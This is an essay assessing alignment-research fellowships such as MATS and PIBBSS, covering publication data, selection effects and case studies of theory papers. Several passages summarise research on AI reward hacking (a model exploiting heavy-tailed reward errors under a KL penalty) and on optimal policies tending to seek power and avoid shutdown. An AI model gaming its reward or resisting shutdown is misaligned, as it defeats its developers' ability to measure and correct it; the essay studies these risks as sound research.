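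Streams ranked 26 of the 55 people in the test's top tier (47%), compared with six of the 50 in the lowest regular tier (12%). A randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher test score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless test. The general application score did about as well, at 62%. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so the test seems to measure something that the rest of the application misses.

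It is less clear whether that something is taste. The streams' rankings are predictions about applicants and don't measure how good their later choices were. Mentors also apparently saw the test scores, which alone would create some agreement between the scores and the rankings. The 24 applicants whom MATS caught misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4, so either current AI systems have decent taste in research directions or the exercise rewards answers that merely sound sensible. In either case, the test would not be easy to use on theorists, and MATS has reported results only for the experimental track.

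MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines mentors' ratings of four qualities at the end of a fellowship: skill in the subject, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission. None of these is independence or choice of problems, so a fellow could get top marks for carrying out the mentor's idea very well.

Reviewers scored applicants on research independence before the program in two of the three cohorts that MATS analyzed, and those scores seemed somewhat useful for predicting the later ratings. All the application features together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings in the three cohorts. MATS summarizes this as under 25%, which is true only of the lowest figure. These figures are imprecise because each analysis included only 55 to 67 fellows. MATS also scored independence only at the start, so its data can't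 be used to tell whether anyone became more independent during the program.

Employers also find it hard to tell from a fellowship whether someone can work independently. In MATS's 2025 interviews, organizations described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the most elusive. They also said that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. If experienced employers often can't recognize independence after three months, fellows can hardly be sure that they have acquired it.

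MATS could learn more by giving its test, or a version for theorists, to fellows and narrowly rejected applicants in the first and last weeks of the program. If the fellows improved more, that would be some evidence that the program had taught them something. Someone would still have to check several years later whether high scorers had chosen better problems.

Until then, the best evidence comes from alumni who went on to lead their own research agendas. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* describes Jesse Hoogland, who joined Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI and became interested there in how AI systems develop during training. He then helped organize two conferences on singular learning theory and the development of neural networks, and now leads Timaeus, a research organization that studies both.

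Hoogland noticed a gap outside his stream's assigned subject, and he credits MATS with setting him up to become a safety researcher. But MATS chose his story for a page that recruits applicants, so we can't tell from it how many other fellows looked for an agenda without finding one. He also developed the idea well after the fellowship, with a growing group of collaborators, so the program may have helped him most by giving him a first question and people to discuss it with.

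## Publishing results, and what alumni figures show

Marta proved her first theorem about trust in one line, so she could post it on a forum the same afternoon. Publishing it in a journal would take months, but she would learn things about the theorem that she could easily miss while proving it.

### What publishing a theorem teaches

Marta's theorem was about an agent B that gives another agent A a report *Q* on whether an action is safe, *X*. If A trusts B, meaning that E[*X* | *Q*] = *Q* under A's beliefs, then the report reduces A's expected squared error in estimating *X* by Var(*Q*).

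Before she submits this, she has to find out what other people have already proved. A search would soon lead her to the law of total variance, which is in most probability textbooks:

Var(*X*) = E[Var(*X* | *Q*)] + Var(E[*X* | *Q*]).

Under her definition, E[*X* | *Q*] is just *Q*, and the law becomes her theorem. She would also learn that statisticians call reports like B's "calibrated" and have studied them for decades. This would be disappointing, but she could build on their work and see which part of her own might be new.

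Suppose she then tries to prove that if A trusts B and B trusts a third process C, then A trusts C. Let *R* be C's reported probability. In her draft, she argues that E[*X* | *R*] = *R* because B trusts C, and that this equation is what it means to trust C, so A must trust C too.

A referee asks whose expectation E is. Marta started with B's expectation and ended with A's, and the theorem turns out to be false. For example, suppose B hasn't seen C's report and always says 50%, which A thinks is right. B believes that C is always correct, but A believes that C is tossing a coin. Then A trusts B and B trusts C, yet when C reports 100%, A still puts the probability at 50%.

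A stranger is less likely than a mentor to overlook a missing assumption. A mentor could catch it too, but two people who have discussed a problem for weeks often fill it in without noticing.

Marta now has to revise. If B has seen C's report and repeats it, then *Q* = *R*, and A's trust in B is already trust in C. With that assumption, the result is true but hardly worth publishing. She needs a weaker assumption that still rules out the coin toss, and has to convince the referee that it is reasonable. Doctoral students often go through this more than once before they finish. A fellow in a ten-week program might manage to submit a draft, but the referee's questions will usually arrive after the program ends, when the mentor may have new fellows.

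### How closely each venue checks a proof

A mathematics journal usually sends a paper to one or two specialists, who should make sure the proof is right. They sometimes miss errors, but they can take as long as they need, and the author has to answer their questions before the editor accepts the paper. Review often takes most of a year.

The big machine-learning conferences take about four months to accept or reject a paper. Each reviewer has a few weeks to assess several papers, and authors usually put long proofs in an appendix that reviewers don't have to read. Acceptance therefore shows that a few people found the result interesting, but is weaker evidence that anyone followed the proof. Acceptance at specialist meetings such as the Conference on Learning Theory is better evidence of that, since most reviewers there prove theorems in their own research.

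Iliad's ODYSSEY conference has proceedings for mathematical alignment. Reviewers in the field are more likely than a probabilist to notice that Marta's first definition of trust ignores rare, dangerous cases. But the field is so small that her referee could easily be a friend of her mentor, and the few reviewers are busy, which limits how carefully they can check. A proof in the proceedings has probably had more scrutiny than one in a forum post and less than one in a good journal, though much depends on the referee.

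Forums are much better at testing definitions than proofs. A commenter on LessWrong might raise the problem of dangerous cases within a day, but nobody has to read a proof in a forum post. If nobody comments, the author can't tell whether the proof is right or whether anyone read it. One alumnus told MATS that they didn't want to write something up just to "get some LW upvotes, and then have that result slipped into oblivion".

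Marta could post her definition early for criticism and send the finished theorem to a journal. A proof in Lean would settle most questions about correctness, but she would still need people to tell her whether the theorem was new.

### Why a theorem takes longer than an experiment

Suppose a fellow needs four lemmas for a theorem and has an independent 80% chance of proving each by the end of a program. The chance of finishing the theorem is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Another fellow plans four small experiments, each with an independent 80% chance of working in time, and could write a decent paper about any three of them. That fellow has an 82% chance of getting enough results for a paper.

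A theorist who has proved only three of the four lemmas a theorem needs has a conjecture and some notes, and a failed proof is seldom worth publishing unless it leads to a counterexample. An experimenter who is missing one of four planned results still has a slightly shorter paper, and can often include an experiment that found no effect.

AI systems could narrow this gap. If they raised the chance of proving each lemma to 95%, the theorist would finish 81% of the time. But AI systems also speed up experiments.

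Even an experimental paper is seldom easy to finish in ten weeks. MATS reported that almost all the fellows in its extension phase, which ran from April to July 2024, had joined because they were just getting started when the main program ended and were far from publishable results. The deadline for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, came about seven weeks into the extension, so a fellow who began an experiment at the start of the main program had about 17 weeks to finish it and write it up. A theorist could aim for the same deadline but would need a complete proof by then.

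### What MATS has counted

MATS has published more about its alumni than the other programs have. It promotes itself partly with totals, such as its June announcement that participants had coauthored more than 200 papers with over 12,300 citations (MATS, 2026). Its surveys and records are a better guide to how many fellows publish.

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written. Only 20% of the respondents had a doctorate, so people without one can clearly publish alignment research in some form, though a LessWrong post may not have been peer reviewed.

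The 2024 extension phase had 36 fellows, 18 of whom took part in a follow-up about five months later. MATS reports that about 75% published their research as a paper, blog post or codebase, but its figures for peer review conflict. According to the report's summary, conferences accepted 57% of the published work. If each fellow who published had one publication, that would be about 43% of all fellows. According to the body of the report, 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper.

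MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* has the most detailed counts. It belongs to the same set of analyses as the earlier figures on research taste. The set's front page (MATS, 2026) is dated May 10 and names no author. The work is presumably internal, since whoever wrote it had MATS's application records and mentor evaluations.

The table shows how many fellows had at least one publication in MATS's records. If someone attended more than once, it counts them only under their latest program.

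| Program | Main program only | Continued into the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 (14%) | No figure |

Altogether, 215 of the 382 fellows had published, or 56%. Leaving out the winter 2026 fellows, who had hardly had time, gives 69%.

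After the winter 2023–24 program, mentors told MATS that 77% of the fellows they evaluated could achieve a paper at a top conference. More than two years later, 33 of the 51 fellows in the table (65%) had a publication of any kind. The groups don't match exactly, and mentors were judging what fellows could do, not what they would do, but their ratings look like a poor substitute for counting papers.

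None of these figures separates theoretical from experimental work. Stream names wouldn't be enough to separate them either, since MATS describes a singular learning theory stream that supports both experiments and proofs.

MATS's *Winter 2024* lists 19 papers from the winter 2023–24 cohort of 63 fellows. Judging by their abstracts, three mainly prove theorems: one on programs that learn about automata, one on errors in the rewards used to train AI systems, and one on whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will accept it in a similar one. This count is rough, and another reader might include a few more, because several of the other papers combine mathematics with experiments.

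Those three papers had 14 citations between them on MATS's list, out of 1,238 for all 19. An experimental paper on whether language models favor their own writing had 449. So MATS's citation total shows almost nothing about its theorists, and a theory fellow shouldn't expect to publish at the same rate as the whole cohort. Dovetail's first fellows, who worked only on theory, wrote no papers.

### Why these figures can't show what the program caused

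Fewer than half the alumni answered the 2024 survey. The publication rate for all alumni would be 31% if none of the others had published, and 85% if all of them had. People with something to report are probably more likely to reply, so the true rate may well be below the survey's 68%.

A later MATS survey, which 123 alumni chose to answer in the third quarter of 2025, gives some evidence of this. All six respondents who had attended only the main program in winter 2023–24 reported a publication, but MATS's records show one for only 14 of the 26 people in that group. Different definitions of a publication may explain some of the gap, but successful alumni were probably also more likely to answer.

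Publication rates depend on how long fellows have had to publish. In the same survey, 33% of the 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension had published. Records from the following May show publications for 63% of that group. Some of the rise may be due to who answered the survey, but the fellows had also had more than half a year longer to finish papers and get them accepted at conferences.

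MATS also admits people who are likely to publish anyway. According to the unsigned analysis, the score reviewers gave an applicant's earlier publication record was the strongest single predictor of publishing after the program in the two latest cohorts. For example, Yevgeny Liokumovich, the Toronto mathematician who was also a PIBBSS fellow in 2024, coauthored the shutdown paper, one of the three theorem papers from winter 2023–24. Both programs can count him as a success, but he could already do original mathematics before he joined either.

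MATS has also become more selective. Its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. If later cohorts publish more, the reason might be better teaching or stronger applicants.

The figures for the extension have the same problem. In the first four programs in the table, 75% of the fellows who continued into the extension had published, compared with 59% of those who didn't. The extra four months or more surely helped some of them finish their papers. But in 2024, fellows needed a mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a good research plan to enter the extension, and MATS turned down 28% of applicants. These conditions favor people whose research was already going well.

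In the 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni how the program had affected their publications. 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. This figure is useful but limited, because "possibly" is a weak answer and people are bad at guessing what they would have done otherwise. Only 8% thought MATS had made their publication much better. Another 14% thought the program had made it appear one to six months earlier, and 10% more than six months earlier.

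### What a comparison group adds

The US National Cancer Institute has a fellowship that trains people with doctorates to work on cancer prevention. *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* (Faupel-Badger, Nelson and colleagues, 2015) used a 2014 survey to compare 119 alumni of the fellowship with 85 applicants who were interviewed but not selected and did postdoctoral training elsewhere. Among the alumni, 52.1% spent most of their working time on cancer prevention, compared with 15.3% of the applicants.

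Limiting the comparison to people who got an interview was a good decision because both groups wanted the same training and had impressed the selection committee. This made them far more alike than alumni and researchers in general.

The odds ratio was about six in the alumni's favor. It fell to about five, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 13, after the researchers adjusted for age, field, employer and other differences. This adjustment is debatable. The fellowship takes place at a government institute and many alumni stay in government, so adjusting for the type of employer may remove part of the fellowship's effect.

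Selection could still have exaggerated the benefit. The committee presumably preferred applicants who seemed most committed to cancer prevention, and the survey couldn't measure how committed they had been. Of the applicants who had left the field, 58% said their interests had changed, compared with 14% of the alumni who had left. The fellowship may have kept people interested, or the committee may have been good at spotting who would stay. Faupel-Badger and colleagues point out that the alumni may also have defined cancer prevention more broadly when describing their own jobs.

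Ten years later, the institute repeated the study. *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* (Sherrer, Faupel-Badger and colleagues, 2026) reported a much smaller gap.

| Survey | Alumni who replied | Applicants who replied | Alumni mainly in the field | Applicants mainly in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 59% | 43% | 52.1% | 15.3% |
| 2024 | 72% | 16% | 49.2% | 30.6% |

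The alumni figure hardly changed, while the applicants' figure doubled. Only a sixth of the applicants replied to the 2024 survey, and Sherrer and colleagues think that an applicant with no connection to the program would have been very unlikely to reply without a good career to report. If so, the survey compares most of the alumni with a few of the most successful applicants, and so understates the fellowship's effect. The applicants also included some who had turned down a place.

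The 2024 results also suggest that prior training matters. Among people with a background in epidemiology, alumni and applicants were about equally likely to work mainly in cancer prevention. Among people without that background, the odds of doing so were about six times as high for alumni as for applicants. These estimates are very imprecise because the epidemiology group included only 16 applicants. But a program could easily make a big difference to newcomers and very little to people who already know the field, and an average over Marta and Ingrid would hide this.

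The cancer fellowship is a good model for evaluating a program, but it lasts up to four years, and many fellows earn a master's degree in public health during it. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what a ten-week program can achieve.

### A study of theory fellows

MATS already has most of what it would need for a similar comparison. In summer 2026, 687 applicants selected its theory track, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Streams ranked 75 of them as people they might take. Of those, 36 received offers and the other 39 went on a waiting list. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains that cohort size limits the number of offers but not the number of people a stream can rank. Some of those 39 were probably nearly as good as the people who got in.

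A researcher could follow both groups. People could apply to several tracks, so some of the 36 offers were for experimental work. The researcher would first have to limit the groups to people whom a theory stream had ranked, and would also have to record what each person had published before the program and whether they had a doctorate or were working toward one.

The researcher could leave out surveys almost entirely, because papers and forum posts are public. A search could also find work by people who wouldn't answer a survey. To treat cohorts equally, it should cover the same number of years after each program. Mathematicians who didn't know which group an author belonged to could then judge whether each theorem was correct and new, and whether anyone else had used it. This would give credit to good theorems posted on forums and avoid counting experimental papers as theory.

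One cohort wouldn't be enough for this comparison. Suppose 40% of the 36 fellows and 20% of the 39 people on the waiting list eventually publish a good theorem. With groups that small, the margin of error on the 20-point difference is also about 20 points, so the result could easily be due to chance. Three cohorts of the same size would reduce the margin to about 12 points.

Streams give offers to the people they rank highest, so some selection effect would remain. MATS could remove it by asking each theory stream to name pairs of applicants it considers equally good, then choosing between them by lottery. Someone has to be turned down anyway, so this would not leave applicants worse off on average. But if the streams could name only 30 such pairs over several years, the margin of error would be about 23 points. The lottery comparison would be fairer but less precise, so it would make sense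 to run both comparisons.

Many people on the waiting list would do something else useful, such as joining another program or starting a doctorate. The study would measure how much MATS adds to what applicants would otherwise have done, which is close to what Marta wants to know. But she would have to wait a long time for the answer, because someone who starts a mathematics doctorate after missing out on MATS will typically need almost six years to finish. A comparison after two or three years would assess many of the doctoral students before they had done their best work, and so make MATS look better than it is.

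## What program alumni produced in agent foundations and learning theory

Comparing alumni with waitlisted applicants would take years, but anyone can already trace a particular theorem's origins. It helps to know what its authors had studied and whether they had the main idea before, during or after the program.

### When rare errors dominate the reward

Companies often train language models on human ratings. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. The scores contain errors, so developers also penalize the language model for drifting too far from the version they started with, called the base model. They usually measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

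D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

where *Q*(*x*) is the base model's probability of giving the answer *x* and *P*(*x*) is the trained model's. The divergence is zero if training changes nothing. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Developers hope that a model close to the base model can't exploit the errors much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this hope can fail. (Goodhart's law is the observation that people spoil a measure by aiming for it.)

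Suppose the score is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is how good the answer really is and *X* is the error. Suppose also that under the base model, large errors are rare but can be enormous:

P(*X* > *t*) = *t*⁻² for *t* ≥ 1.

An error above *t* = 10⁶ then has probability *q* = 10⁻¹². Now change the model so that it gives such answers with probability *p* = *t*^(−1/2), which is once in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before. Those answers raise the expected score by at least about 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. The divergence is only

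*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

A larger *t* raises the expected score more, with less divergence. At *t* = 10¹⁰, the expected score rises by at least 100,000 with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If *V* has no extreme values, the average answer is hardly better than before, because almost all the answers come from the same distribution. A developer who watched only the score and the divergence would see a large improvement.

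Kwa and colleagues proved this for all heavy-tailed errors *X*, those for which *e*^(*at*) P(*X* > *t*) grows without bound for every positive *a*. For any target score and any limit on the divergence, some model reaches the score while staying within the limit. The penalty works much better with light-tailed errors. If P(*X* > *t*) = *e*^(−*t*), a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average error by only about 0.2.

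Light tails alone don't guarantee good answers. With a penalty of strength β, the best model multiplies the base probability of each answer by a factor proportional to *e*^(*U*/β), which equals *e*^(*V*/β) *e*^(*X*/β). If the error *X* is independent of the true value *V*, the factor *e*^(*X*/β) doesn't affect *V*, and *e*^(*V*/β) favors good answers. Weakening the penalty then improves the answers without limit, as long as *V* has no upper bound.

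Without independence, this can go wrong. Suppose *V* has a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4 when *V* is between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. If a developer keeps only answers with extremely high scores, nearly all of them will be mediocre answers with lucky errors. The expected *V* approaches 1 and stays there, however high the developer sets the bar. (A footnote in the paper gives this limit as 0, which is a slip, but the point stands because the answers stop improving.)

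Kwa and colleagues also tested two publicly available reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A model that used the best string they found 1% of the time would have a divergence above 13 nats, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. So they did not observe the failure the theorem describes in these models. Training might also never find the harmful models even when they exist, and a bounded reward rules them out. But a bound can cause other problems. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid making a very large loss even larger.

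### How much of this was MATS

Thomas Kwa studied computer science at Caltech, according to *Thomas Kwa*, his staff profile at METR, the nonprofit where he now works on measuring AI capabilities. He also spent a year at MIRI before joining MATS. Kwa (2023) recalls in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* that he worked there full-time from September 2022 to March 2023, then quarter-time until September, in a small, loosely mentored team.

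The first version of the result appeared that year, in the May 2023 post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* It described a theorem for a simpler setting, in which someone keeps only answers above a threshold and the error is independent of the true value. Drake Thomas writes in the post that he once assumed hard enough optimization of any imperfect measure would fail. The calculation for normal distributions changed his mind, but he then decided it had made him too optimistic.

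According to *Thomas Kwa's research journal*, Kwa was applying to MATS in November 2023 and still hoped to strengthen the theorem. On November 14, he and Aryan Bhatt found a counterexample to an idea Drake Thomas had for extending it. Two weeks later, he had a proof sketch for a case without independence, but he didn't think it was very significant. A week after that, he learned that Adrià Garriga-Alonso's and Alex Turner's MATS streams had accepted him. He was already working with Garriga-Alonso on a network that plays Go.

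In May 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* dropped the independence assumption, which its authors considered the weakest part of the earlier work. The full paper followed as a preprint in July, 14 months after the first post. ML Anthology's *Kwa, Thomas* lists a workshop version at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and then the main paper at NeurIPS in December, 19 months after the first post.

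The paper is one of the three theorem papers among MATS's winter 2023–24 publications, and MATS names Kwa and Drake Thomas as its fellows on it. But Kwa had the problem, the first theorem and both collaborators before MATS accepted him. The paper's acknowledgments list the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, and MATS appears nowhere in it. METR describes his MATS research as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. MATS may well have given him the time and company he needed to turn some posts into a conference paper, but it can't take credit for teaching him to find the problem.

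The field would probably have had a similar theorem fairly soon without this paper, because others were also working on the problem. Three months after the preprint, El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that the strength of Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, had already proposed a way to measure how badly a proxy fails in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

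### Factored space models

Magdalena Wache's work at PIBBSS in 2024 is easier to attribute because the paper, *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), lists what each author did. The paper presents a theory of cause and dependence that still works when some quantities are functions of others.

Researchers usually represent causes by a graph, with a point for each variable and an arrow from cause to effect. They use a rule called d-separation to work out from the graph which variables must be independent. But suppose *Y* is the average energy of the particles in a gas and *Z* is a noisy thermometer reading of *Y*. Someone who knows *Y* learns nothing more about *Z* from the individual energies, and someone who knows the individual energies learns nothing more from *Y*, since they can calculate it. No graph can represent both facts by d-separation while also allowing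 *Z* to depend on the gas.

This matters for alignment because high-level concepts in a neural network, if they exist, are presumably functions of many low-level activations, and a theory isn't much help in relating the two unless it can include both in the same model.

Garrabrant and colleagues model observations as functions of independent sources of randomness. They call a finite set of outcomes Ω a factored space if it is a product Ω₁ × Ω₂ × … × Ωₙ, with one factor for each source. A distribution factorizes over Ω if the sources are independent under it. A factored space model of some observations is a factored space with a function from its outcomes to the observations, such that some factorizing distribution gives the observations their correct probabilities.

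In a simple example with two coins, each coin is a factor with values 0 and 1. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the two results, and let *M* be 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, so *X*₁ has history {1}, *X*₂ has {2}, and *M* has {1, 2}. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap, so *X*₁ and *X*₂ are structurally independent, but neither is structurally independent of *M*.

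Learning something can change a variable's history. If someone learns that the coins match, the remaining outcomes are 00 and 11, so knowing the first coin is enough to know the second. In the general definition, a set *J* of factors generates a variable given an event *C* if the factors in *J* determine the variable within *C*, and *C* is a product of a condition on the factors in *J* and a separate condition on the rest. The history given *C* is the smallest set that generates the variable given *C*. The event {00, 11} isn't a product of separate conditions on the two coins, so each coin's history given a match is {1, 2}.

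The main theorem is that *X* and *Y* are structurally independent given *Z* (their histories are disjoint for every value of *Z*) exactly when they are statistically independent given *Z* in every probability distribution that factorizes over Ω.

The word "every" matters here. With two fair coins, *X*₁ and *M* are statistically independent, because seeing the first coin doesn't help anyone guess whether the second will match it. But their histories overlap, so according to the theorem some pair of biased coins must make them dependent. If the second coin shows 0 with probability 51%, the chance of a match is 51% when the first coin shows 0 and 49% when it shows 1. (The paper biases the first coin instead, which doesn't work, since a fair second coin matches it half the time regardless. The mistake is only in the illustration.)

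Scott Garrabrant, who has a doctorate in mathematics, invented the framework and published it in 2021 as finite factored sets, along with the first proof of the theorem. Sam Eisenstat contributed earlier ideas and examples. Matthias Mayer recast the theory in its present form and found a more elegant proof, and Leon Lang worked on how to explain that proof. Holger Dell gave regular feedback and edited the paper.

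Wache worked out how the models relate to graphs and wrote most of the paper, including its structure, examples, figures and links to other research. She also formalized proofs. The paper lists her, Garrabrant and Mayer as equal contributors.

PIBBSS describes this fairly, crediting her with a comprehensive formalization and praising her "strong distillation work" (making a difficult theory clear). The fellowship began in June 2024 and the preprint appeared in December, so her part took about six months. The theory was already more than three years old. Her affiliations on the paper include MIRI as well as PIBBSS, so the program wasn't her only source of support.

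This is a better result for a short program than most of Dovetail's explanatory posts, because other researchers can cite a complete paper and check its proofs. It also suggests that making a senior researcher's half-readable theory usable is a sensible job for someone with a few months and good mathematical judgment. Someone like Tomas could learn a lot from that. But the project came with its definitions and main theorem, so it gives no practice in deciding what to define.

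### Vanessa Kosoy's fellows

Newcomers to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda usually have to learn infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its belief over complete descriptions of its environment, and the true environment is usually too complicated to be among them. An infra-Bayesian agent can use partial descriptions. For example, it might believe that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0 and hold no belief about the odd-numbered ones. It then considers every distribution that fits this belief and picks the action with the best worst-case result. It will therefore bet that an even-numbered bit is 0, but won't bet on an odd-numbered one.

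David Matolcsi worked on infra-Bayesianism as a MATS fellow under Kosoy in winter 2022–23. In *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* (2023), he wrote that after about three months of reading he was nowhere near understanding the theory in detail. He reported Kosoy's view that only three people fully understood the original series of posts. Matolcsi wrote several posts explaining and criticizing the theory that were useful to later newcomers, but the main difficulty was clearly reaching the research frontier.

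Another fellow, Ali Cataltepe, worked on a more self-contained problem and wrote a theorem paper with Kosoy, *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (2024). Of the three papers from MATS's winter 2023–24 program, this is the one on automata, which are machines with finitely many internal states. Many algorithms that learn about automata slow down as the number of states grows, even when the machine is easy to describe. For example, a machine that stores the last 20 bits of its input needs 2²⁰ states, or about a million, although its description takes one line.

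Cataltepe and Kosoy defined a language of diagrams for building such machines from smaller parts, so that the size of the diagram reflects how hard the machine is to describe. They proved that, under certain conditions, the machines run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The preprint appeared about four months after the program began. It doesn't supply the learning algorithm that would make the language useful to an agent, so the theorems are a first step. Because the only other author was the mentor, an outsider can't tell who chose the problem or had the main idea.

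In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), a full-length example of work on the agenda, Kosoy herself studied a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options without knowing how well they pay. In the standard problem, each option has a fixed distribution of payoffs, but in hers an adversary picks each option's distribution from a set every round. Suppose option A pays $1 half the time, while the adversary can set option B's chance of paying $1 anywhere from 30% to 90%. B guarantees an average of only 30 cents, so the learner should settle on A. Kosoy gave an algorithm for certain families of these problems and proved a limit on how much it loses while it learns.

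The 75-page journal version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. MIRI, the charity Effective Ventures and a student scholarship from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem supported the work. It is therefore closer to doctoral research than to a fellowship project, although alignment funders paid for part of it.

Other researchers are now using the agenda. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) both cite Kosoy's work. These citations suggest that the theory is spreading, but they aren't evidence that a mentorship program trained the people who cite it.

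### John Wentworth's fellows and other theory projects

Thomas Larsen joined Wentworth's MATS stream in summer 2022 and Nate Soares's the following winter. His best-known work from that time, according to MATS's *Thomas Larsen*, was a detailed overview of what different alignment researchers were doing. He then worked at MIRI, left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization, and now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

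Larsen told MATS that without the program he would have studied infra-Bayesianism independently, because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He thinks he learned more than three times as fast with MATS as he would have without it. The program succeeded in improving his judgment about the field, but that judgment led him away from mathematical alignment and into policy and forecasting.

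MATS's publication figures can't show how many of Kosoy's and Wentworth's fellows gave up theory. At least two of the six alumni discussed so far (Kwa, Drake Thomas, Wache, Matolcsi, Cataltepe and Larsen) have done so. Larsen is one, and another is Kwa, who now measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Some alumni continue with theory. One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey was doing "prosaic agent foundations" at MIRI, and another was applying game theory and decision theory to AI safety in graduate school.

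Other programs have also supported work close to Wentworth's. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2023 fellowship describes Aysja Johnson's project, which argues that natural abstractions save an organism energy, which would explain why evolution favors them. The argument supports Wentworth's conjecture conceptually but does not prove it.

Two other PIBBSS fellows that year worked on decision theory. Martín Soto looked for an algorithm for choosing policies that doesn't update on new information in the usual way, but tries to follow the policy it would have wanted to commit to in advance. His algorithm had many of the properties he wanted but lacked some important ones, and he also mapped out which properties are incompatible. Cecilia Wood studied agents that can rewrite their own goals and asked whether an agent designed to optimize less aggressively would choose to stay that way.

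One mentor said they learned a theorem from their fellow about when an agent is reflectively stable, which roughly means that it wouldn't want to change how it makes decisions. The fellow proved that a weak form of this is equivalent to dynamic consistency, where an agent carries out the plans it made earlier. PIBBSS withheld both names.

These are respectable results for three months, but PIBBSS's typical fellow in 2023 was near the end of a doctorate or already past it. One mentor praised a fellow who sent pages of useful mathematics and philosophy every week "with very little effort from me in terms of guidance". A fellow like that hardly needed an apprenticeship. PIBBSS let a handful of fellows work without a mentor and thinks this went well. That arrangement makes sense for Ingrid but would be unlikely to work for Marta.

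### What people with doctoral training produced

The best-known theorem in agent foundations is probably the one in *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. For example, someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of π might sensibly think there is a 10% chance that it is 7, although the answer is already fixed.

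Garrabrant and his coauthors treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A contract on a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 10% is a price of 10 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. They built an algorithm that achieves this and proved that, among many other good properties, its probabilities converge over time and it learns to trust its own future beliefs in a precise sense. Marta's invented problem about trust is a related question.

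Of the five authors, Garrabrant and Critch had doctorates in mathematics, Benson-Tilsen was a graduate student at Berkeley, and Soares and Taylor didn't have doctorates. This is good evidence that someone without a doctorate can help write a major theorem paper. But Soares and Taylor were working full-time at MIRI alongside people with doctorates, which no ten-week program can offer. A shorter version of the paper appeared in 2017 at TARK, a conference on reasoning about knowledge and rationality.

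Alexander Turner did his work on power-seeking as a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University. In a small example of his basic idea, an agent can turn left and be shut down, or turn right and later choose among three other outcomes. If rewards for the four outcomes are drawn at random from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so turning right is optimal three times out of four.

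Turner and four coauthors, including his supervisor Prasad Tadepalli, extended this to a wide class of environments in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and often to avoid shutdown. The first preprint came out in December 2019 and the final version at NeurIPS in 2021. Turner finished his thesis on the subject in 2022 and later became a MATS mentor.

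Turner has since warned against using these theorems to predict how trained AI systems will behave, because training doesn't generally produce optimal policies. He had several years, a supervisor and referees during his doctorate, and still came to doubt that he had formalized the right thing. A longer apprenticeship evidently doesn't ensure that a researcher chooses the right definitions, though it did give Turner time to publish a more general version of the theory before he graduated.

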